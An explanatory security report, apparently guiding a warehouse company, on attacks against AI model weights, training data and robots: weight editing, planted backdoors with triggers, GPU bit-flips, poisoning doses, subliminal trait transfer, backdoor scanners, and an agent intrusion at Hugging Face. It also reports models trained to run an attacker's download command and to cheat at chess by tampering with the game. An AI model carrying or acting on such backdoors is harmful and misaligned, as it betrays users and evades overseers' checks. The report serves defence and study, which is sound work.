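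Attackers can also target the repository that hosts the weights. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that five datasets were the only customer content accessed.

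### Edited weights

Someone who has a copy of a model can change one of its answers without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues published a well-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which others can use to correct facts as well as to falsify them. The method treats one layer's table of weights, W, as a store of associations. When the model reads a name, the layer receives a list of numbers, k, that represents the name. It returns W × k, which later layers turn into an answer. The editor works out the list v that would lead to a different answer, then replaces W with:

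W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ

Here u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk equals 1 for this name and is close to 0 for most other inputs. The edited layer therefore returns exactly v for this name and nearly its old output for those other inputs.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the real developer's name with one letter missing. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.1%.

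A general test is unlikely to reveal an edit to the weights unless it includes a question whose answer the edit changed. Comparing the file with the original reveals the edit immediately, because one layer's table differs while the rest are identical. This comparison is easy for a downloaded model whose real publisher is known, but harder once the company has fine-tuned the model, since fine-tuning may change every layer.

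### Backdoors trained in before release

A developer, or an intruder on the developer's training machine, can train a backdoor into a model before anyone else sees it. An attacker without access to that machine can do the same by poisoning the training data. Either way, the model behaves normally until its input contains the backdoor's trigger.

Checking hashes cannot reveal a backdoor that is already in the publisher's genuine file. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to find it. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a random three-token sequence has about a 1 in 33 trillion chance of matching it. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoor behaviour, and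 one of them, adversarial training, made the backdoor harder to detect. The remaining ways to find such a backdoor are to examine how the developer trained the model or to scan the finished weights for traces.

### Bits flipped in memory

A model can also change after its file has passed every check. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. When a program reads one row of memory repeatedly and very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip a bit there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data without permission.

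Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use it against a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Their program shared an Nvidia A6000 with a victim's image classifier. They made up to 50 attempts on each of five classifiers, taking about 30 minutes per model, and recorded the worst result from a single flipped bit.

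| Image classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% |

The test has 1,000 categories, so the damaged models did no better than guessing. One bit can do this because a 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and dominates the calculations that use it. Flips in less important bits left the average accuracy at 71.24%.

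The researchers found only eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the two other GPUs they tried, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They recommended error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair a single flip. ECC slowed their machine learning tests by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

Two later attacks make that advice look inadequate. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain control of the GPU's entire memory, with ECC switched off. Without changing the weights, they altered one branch in an Nvidia code library that models use for arithmetic, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. Then, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall close enough together to defeat the correction.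 On an A6000 with ECC switched on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each forcing a reset, and the researchers could still take control of the machine.

These attacks have been carried out on real hardware in laboratories, so a threat map should class them as demonstrated. They leave the file on disk intact, so its hash still matches. Hashing the copy in memory would reveal flipped weights but would miss GPUBreach's altered library. A better check is to run a few fixed inputs through the model at regular intervals and compare the outputs with those recorded at release. ECC is still worth having, partly because the GPU counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise in that count is a warning sign.

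The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU. The warehouse company's robots run only the company's software, so the rented training machine is more exposed. The company should rent a whole GPU and ask whether ECC is on, because GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers leave it off by default.

### What each check can prove

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, which also give the firmest answers.

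| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Opening the weights runs no hidden program | Edits and backdoors in the numbers, or harmful code supplied beside them |
| Hash | The file is identical to one particular earlier file | Any flaw in that earlier file, or a change in memory |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key released this file | Poisoned training, a dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
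| Provenance record | Which data, code and base model the signer claims to have used | False claims, or bad data that the signer didn't notice |
| Comparison with a reference copy | Where the weights differ, and by how much | Flaws that both copies share |
| Behavioural tests | The model behaves well on inputs like those in the tests | Behaviour that needs a trigger |
| Backdoor scan | The model shows none of the traces the scanner looks for | Backdoors that leave other traces, or none |

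The best-known safe format is safetensors, developed at Hugging Face. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers, and loading it cannot call a function. But many repositories also contain Python scripts that the model needs. If the warehouse company runs those scripts without reading them, the safe format gives it very little protection. The company should first open a new model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

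A hash on a download page offers little protection against tampering, because someone who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. To solve this problem, the publisher signs a list of the files' hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is genuine and that the files match it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool can also use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years.

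A signature shows who released a file. In Mithril's experiment, a signature check would have exposed the impostor, provided the user knew which developer's signature to expect. However, a valid signature does not show that the weights are free of backdoors. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and a check would find the signature valid.

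A signed provenance record covers the training run as well as the finished file. The warehouse company can sign its own fine-tuning records, but it must trust the publisher's claims about the base model, since repeating the training to check them would cost far too much.

Behavioural tests give a statistical estimate of how often a robot moves dangerously. If 3,000 randomly chosen picks produce no dangerous movement, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1% for picks like those in the test. This doesn't cover a rare label or phrase that an attacker chose because no tester would think of it.

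### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The limit on scanning is partly mathematical. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest firm hired to train a classifier can deliver one with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes searches too slow to be practical.

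Their first construction uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor, a different purpose from the one above. The firm gives a classifier an extra component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature made with the firm's private key. If it does, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works as usual. A tester who can query both the original and the altered version will not find an input on which they differ, because that would mean forging a signature. This works with any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model, since someone who studies its structure may notice the extra component.

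The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simpler networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. In one such network, the first layer multiplies the input by these numbers and takes cosines of the results, and training adjusts only how the cosines are weighted and combined. An honest firm draws the random numbers from a bell curve, while a dishonest one can use a distribution that looks the same but depends on a secret list of numbers, s. Adding s to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, ignoring whole turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign and the classifier's decision flips. To tell the two distributions apart without knowing s, a tester would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers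 believe has no fast solution.

These proofs depend on conditions that a defender can sometimes change. The firm must control the training, and in the second construction it must also choose the random numbers, so a client could block that construction by verifying that the numbers were chosen at random. The proofs also assume that certain problems are hard to solve, which could turn out to be false. The second proof covers only certain simple networks, not large language models or robot models. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that a firm can make a backdoor survive later training by the client, so fine-tuning may not remove it.

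The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but other backdoors may still be detectable. Researchers who study backdoors in language models have mostly planted them by ordinary fine-tuning on examples that contain a trigger. This process does nothing to hide the backdoor and leaves traces that a scanner can look for. An attacker skilled enough to use the cryptographic method would escape such a scanner, and nobody could tell from the scan results how many attackers had done so.

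### How well scanners work

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, has the best published error rates among recent methods that need only the model's files. It relies on two traces. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and they process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
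2. It searches these outputs for strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. It then measures how little the model connects the question to the added piece, how predictable the output becomes and how far it departs from the normal answer. The ten strongest candidates go forward.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

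The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile phrase. It caught 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge as a recurring string or wasn't among the last ten candidates. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when given a trigger. For one of the five it caught, the string it found was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

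Zero false alarms in 13 models is encouraging but weak evidence. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still check 13 of them without a mistake about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters most to a repository. If ten of its 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught about nine of them and had a false-alarm rate of only 1% would also flag about 100 clean models.

The researchers also ran two scanners from 2025 on their fixed-phrase models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt, on the theory that a model that already has a backdoor does so more easily.

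| Backdoored model | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |

Both older scanners did worse in this comparison than their developers had reported. The team behind the winning scanner ran the comparison and trained nearly all of the test models, so an independent trial might find a smaller gap. ICLScan also had the advantage of being given the hostile phrase, which a real defender wouldn't know.

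Other methods compare the suspect with a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a public model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour without the hidden one. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of test prompts and ranks the groups by how much the models differ. A perfect ranking scores 1. The method scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a rebuilt version of the 2024 sleeper agent, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

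These scores measure how soon a human reviewer would find something suspicious. They don't measure error rates or show whether a company should reject a model. The method has a wider reach because it also detects hidden behaviour that didn't come from poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the Microsoft approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The Microsoft approach depends on that memorisation.

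*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor test that examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step than the others. Its original false-alarm rate had been misleadingly low because every clean model in the sample used to measure it was trained with the same recipe. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. However, the models are small, and for one of the three model families the alarm threshold is based on a single clean example.

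No scanner has an established error rate for the warehouse company's type of model. Microsoft's team tested only language models, not models that also process images, although robot models can carry backdoors too. The attacker can also adapt, for instance by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the clues the scanner relies on.

The company can load the base model only from a safe format, check the publisher's signature, compare the hash on every robot with the release record and replay a fixed set of camera images each morning. These checks would expose a malicious file, an edited copy and most damage in memory, but not a backdoor that the publisher trained in. The threat map should therefore mark such a backdoor as "not excluded" and list the speed limiter outside the model as the main defence.

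## Judging exposure to poisoned training data

Checks on finished weights can't rule out a backdoor that came from the publisher's training data, so the warehouse company also has to judge how easily someone could have put bad data there. The company doesn't control the data used to train its base model, but it has a great deal of control over its own 50,000 demonstrations. For each source, it needs to know who can add data and how much bad data is enough to do harm.

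### Ways into the training data

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, and most of the text for it comes from the public web. An attacker can add to that text by posting comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set, using saved copies of web pages so as not to affect live sites. Of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that remove junk, other languages and poor writing. The chance of success on a random page is therefore:

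0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the training set would have to try about 190,000 random pages. On the same figures, they would need to try only about 6,300 if they chose pages with comment sections. Adverts don't offer a similar route, because the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) don't save advert text.

People are already trying to poison training data collected from the web. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will find it. The campaign's effect on models is unknown.

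Attackers can also poison training data by buying expired domain names. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of an address lets the domain lapse, someone else can buy it and put different images there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. They bought some expired domains, served only error pages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of one dataset, altering 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no signs that anyone had used this method on the two datasets they checked,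 but they did that search more than three years ago.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia. Its editors remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia took twice a month, copying pages in a predictable order. An edit made just before a page is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it minutes later. The researchers could usually predict when a page would be copied to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could have put edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

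Companies also pay people to label data or to choose the better of two answers, and a dishonest labeller can reverse the choices. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever a prompt contains a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme about backdoors, describes an earlier laboratory attack through human feedback and calls one common method of preference training "surprisingly susceptible". There seems to be no public case of a real attacker corrupting purchased labels, but feedback and samples from a system's own users have caused damage, as with Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal.

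The table shows where the warehouse company is exposed to each route. It adds two data sources, fine-tuning sets and text written by other models, and the evidence for both comes later.

| Route | Evidence level | Exposure at the warehouse company |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Feasible, with real attempts of unknown effect | Base model |
| Expired domains | Demonstrated up to the point of serving bad images | Base model, if its publisher downloaded images from a list |
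| Editable encyclopedias | Feasible | Base model |
| Purchased labels | Feasible | Labelling firm's descriptions of the demonstrations |
| User feedback | Realized | Logs in which warehouse staff mark a pick as good or bad |
| Fine-tuning sets | Demonstrated through a commercial fine-tuning service | The 50,000 demonstrations |
| Data from other models | Feasible | Instructions that the labelling firm writes with a language model |

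A false answer from an AI product doesn't prove that anyone poisoned its training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated false posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages it has just retrieved, so the posts may have caused the error without changing any weights. A threat map should record such a case as manipulated input unless the false answer persists when the model can't access the posts.

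### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses 72 language models trained from scratch to test researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. That assumption made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a huge amount of text.

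The 72 models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The datasets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise.

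To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 50 means each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly broken down by that point. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

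The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number needed under the old assumption, for documents of the same length.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

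For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 620. The gap would be greater for even larger models if the same number of documents still sufficed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They trained a model of 6.9 billion weights, starting from halfway through its original training, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training updates that include poisoned examples, which would explain why examples concentrated in a few updates worked less well. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples in their larger training sets.

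The researchers also planted a more dangerous behavior by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests. The pattern also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

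This is strong evidence against judging exposure by percentages, but weaker evidence that 250 documents are enough for any attack. The behaviours planted in pretraining were simple and did little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether those backdoors survive the safety training developers do before release, and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Document length also matters. The comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

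### Harmful behaviour and later training

An attacker can do harm without a trigger by teaching a model false information. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relations. This defence depends on having such a database, and most subjects outside medicine lack one.

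Safety training removes only some planted behaviour. The TrojAI report summarises an older experiment that poisoned 0.1% of pretraining data with four aims. Three effects lasted through safety training: producing gibberish, favouring false claims and revealing hidden prompts. A backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests was less persistent. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

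That suggests that larger models lose poisoned behaviour more easily, but a newer experiment suggests the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, 0.1% of its 100 billion tokens, and then gave the models clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or a file path containing a particular company's name. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

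| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally likely to trigger it, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. Those rates may be enough for an attacker with thousands of victims. The file path is also the more worrying trigger because a victim's own computer can supply it without the attacker doing anything.

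The same experiment suggests that a useful attack which survives later training takes far more poison than the gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents, though this was a single training run. At their lowest dose, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. With the rare string, the finished 4-billion-weight model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that backdoors survive safety training, but that study did not test this.

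Results on later training alone are just as mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training disabled a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in coding agents, but that subsequent reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and sometimes strengthen it. An attacker who controls how a backdoor is inserted can also make it last longer.

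The 13-billion-parameter model from 2025 still appears to be the largest that anyone has reported poisoning during pretraining. The best current models are probably much larger, and these experiments don't show whether the effect of poisoning gets weaker or stronger at that scale.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned examples can look harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a student model on the rest, and the student developed the same preference. In their tests, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

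van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and broadly confirmed it. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Some animals became less popular with the student, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

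Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the instructions at the top of the prompt. A student model trained with one standard instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction present and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

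That objection is now somewhat weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. Among the students that beat every comparison student, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they came from different families.

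The effect matters more for security if it can pass on harmful behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. They also passed on a backdoor that made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so 23.5% of the time for women's names and never for men's. In both tests the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which someone who buys a finished dataset wouldn't receive. The backdoor also passed through plain text, but that test used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

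Adding clean data can make poisoned training data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model told to answer in German. Every request in this data contained the name Michael. The student never answered in German, but when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose requests used other names or none, it did so for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

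They explain this with a simple model in which the trait depends on the task (writing number lists) and on the trigger (the name):

trait = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned data, the task (writing a list) and the trigger (a mention of Michael) always occur together, so training can determine only their combined effect on the trait, German output. The model tends to associate the trait with the task, so the trait doesn't appear when someone mentions Michael in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, which pushes the task's effect towards zero, so the trigger has to account for the German. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and one model learned the trait without any clean data once it had 100,000 poisoned examples.

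Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with more harmful data. They fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a test, under an instruction that asked for this. When the training set contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, about the same as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the set, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%.

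The warehouse company's labelling firm generates data with a language model. Written instructions for 50,000 picks could look sensible and still carry a trait from that model, so the company should record which model wrote them. The risk is greatest if that model shares a base with the company's own, which is unlikely here.

### Controls, in the order to apply them

A company should begin by recording where each item of data came from, who supplied it and when. This record helps the company trace everything that came from a bad source, though it doesn't block attacks. A developer can also use the record to give less weight to anonymous web text, as Hu and colleagues suggest.

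Exposure also depends on whether the dataset has been frozen and hashed. If the publisher of a list of images includes a hash of each one, a downloader can reject any image that has changed since. This stops the expired-domain attack completely but discards a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues checked 3.3 million images from a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing. A company that keeps its own copy avoids this loss. As with weights, hashing can't reveal poison that was already there when the hashes were made.

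Waiting before freezing a dataset helps when strangers can edit its text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before completing a snapshot, editors would have reverted 90% of bad edits by then, up from 50%. Slow, subtle changes to rarely read articles would still get through. The warehouse company could hold new recordings for a week before using them, which would give it time to hear about a stolen account.

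Filtering is less effective than its removal rates suggest. The filters in Graf and colleagues' study rejected about 94% of the planted comments that reached them, but also about 93% of ordinary ones, so they were removing poor pages and barely distinguishing poison from ordinary text. The poison that remains matters more because an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the training set. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000, which is hard for one person posting by hand but not for a program.

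The style of the poisoned documents also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents that imitated chatbot conversations were easy to recognise by their format and achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% came from documents that read like ordinary technical notes. Having another model rewrite all the text is a stronger measure. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

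Hidden traits are even harder to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that found and prevented hidden traits without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. The test data came from a 7-billion-weight model given a trait by a simple instruction, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a determined attacker.

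Limiting how much each contributor supplies makes it harder for one bad supplier to do damage. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but the poisoning experiments suggest that the limit should be a number of examples, not a percentage. Suppose 20 remote operators recorded the warehouse company's demonstrations, 2,500 each. A 5% limit would allow that, yet each operator would have supplied ten times the 250 documents that were enough to make a language model produce gibberish. Collecting the same 50,000 demonstrations with fewer than 250 from each operator would take more than 200 operators. That threshold comes from text and may not apply to robot movements, which need separate tests. The company can still ensure that no operator supplies all the examples of one task, such as picking near people. An attacker who controls several accounts can get around any limit, so the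 company also needs to know who is behind each one.

Testing checkpoints during training can show when a problem began. Souly and colleagues saw their backdoors emerge at similar stages of training, but they knew the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't. Early checkpoints can also look clean when they are poisoned. Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the malicious command straight after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. After the first fine-tuning on clean data, the largest model produced it on 92% of prompts with the file-path trigger, by the same one-in-32 measure. Standard ability tests did not reveal the poisoning, as poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

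The company should therefore test after every training stage, using a model trained on the full mixture of data. Testing each supplier's data separately isn't enough, because Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained on the poisoned part alone may behave well. Scanning the finished weights gives the company another chance to find a backdoor.

The last control is to keep a clean version to return to. In Souly and colleagues' tests, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the rate varied between poisoned models, so it is a poor substitute for restarting from a clean version. The warehouse company should keep the original base model, every dated set of demonstrations and the weights from before each new batch. If it discovers that an operator's account was compromised, the company can delete that operator's 2,500 recordings and fine-tune the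 base model again on the other 47,500.

Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the poison was in the base model, because every version the company has kept descends from it. The company would then have to choose another base model and repeat the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers of software agents can't guarantee clean data and should check commands before a computer runs them. The warehouse company's equivalent of this check is the speed limiter.

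## Checking a robot's wireless links, sensors and updates

Since a backdoor may survive every test, the warehouse company depends on a speed limiter outside the model. The limiter is useful only if an attacker who breaks into the robot can't switch it off. The company therefore has to check every route from the robot's radios to its motors.

### A robot's layers

The table lists the layers from the outside in.

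| Layer | What an attacker gains | What should stop the attack going deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and network links | The robot's traffic, the Wi-Fi password and a chance to send commands | A different key for each robot, checks on every message and a network that carries only robots |
| Phone app and cloud account | The owner's powers, from anywhere in the world | Proof that the account owns the robot, and local limits that no cloud command can override |
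| Operating software | Weights, logs and passwords, and the ability to run any program | Start-up checks that accept only signed software, and few permissions for each program |
| Sensors | A false picture of the robot's position or surroundings | Comparison with sensors that the same attack can't fool |
| Motor controllers | Direct control of speed, force and position | Limits inside the controller that the main computer can't change |
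| Emergency stop | The power to halt the robot, or to prevent anyone else from halting it | A separate circuit that works without the main computer |

Real robots don't always keep these layers apart. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ten flaws in the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. Only one concerned the robot's language model. The phone app accepted any server as genuine, so someone on the same network could read and change its traffic with Unitree's cloud. The app also relayed movement commands from any other app on the phone. The cloud service assigned an unclaimed robot to whoever completed the Bluetooth set-up first, and its weak checks let an attacker cancel the real owner's claim. Every robot had the same simple password for full access over the local network, and owners didn't have to change it. Someone who connected a cable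 to the robot could copy or replace all its software.

Researchers know less about the innermost layers. *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that they have paid little attention to weaknesses in the safety algorithms of humanoid robots. The warehouse company can test its own machines by having an engineer take administrator control of one robot on a fenced test stand, then try to exceed the speed limit and block the emergency stop. If either attempt works, that protection depends on a computer the attacker may control, and the threat map shouldn't list it as an independent defence.

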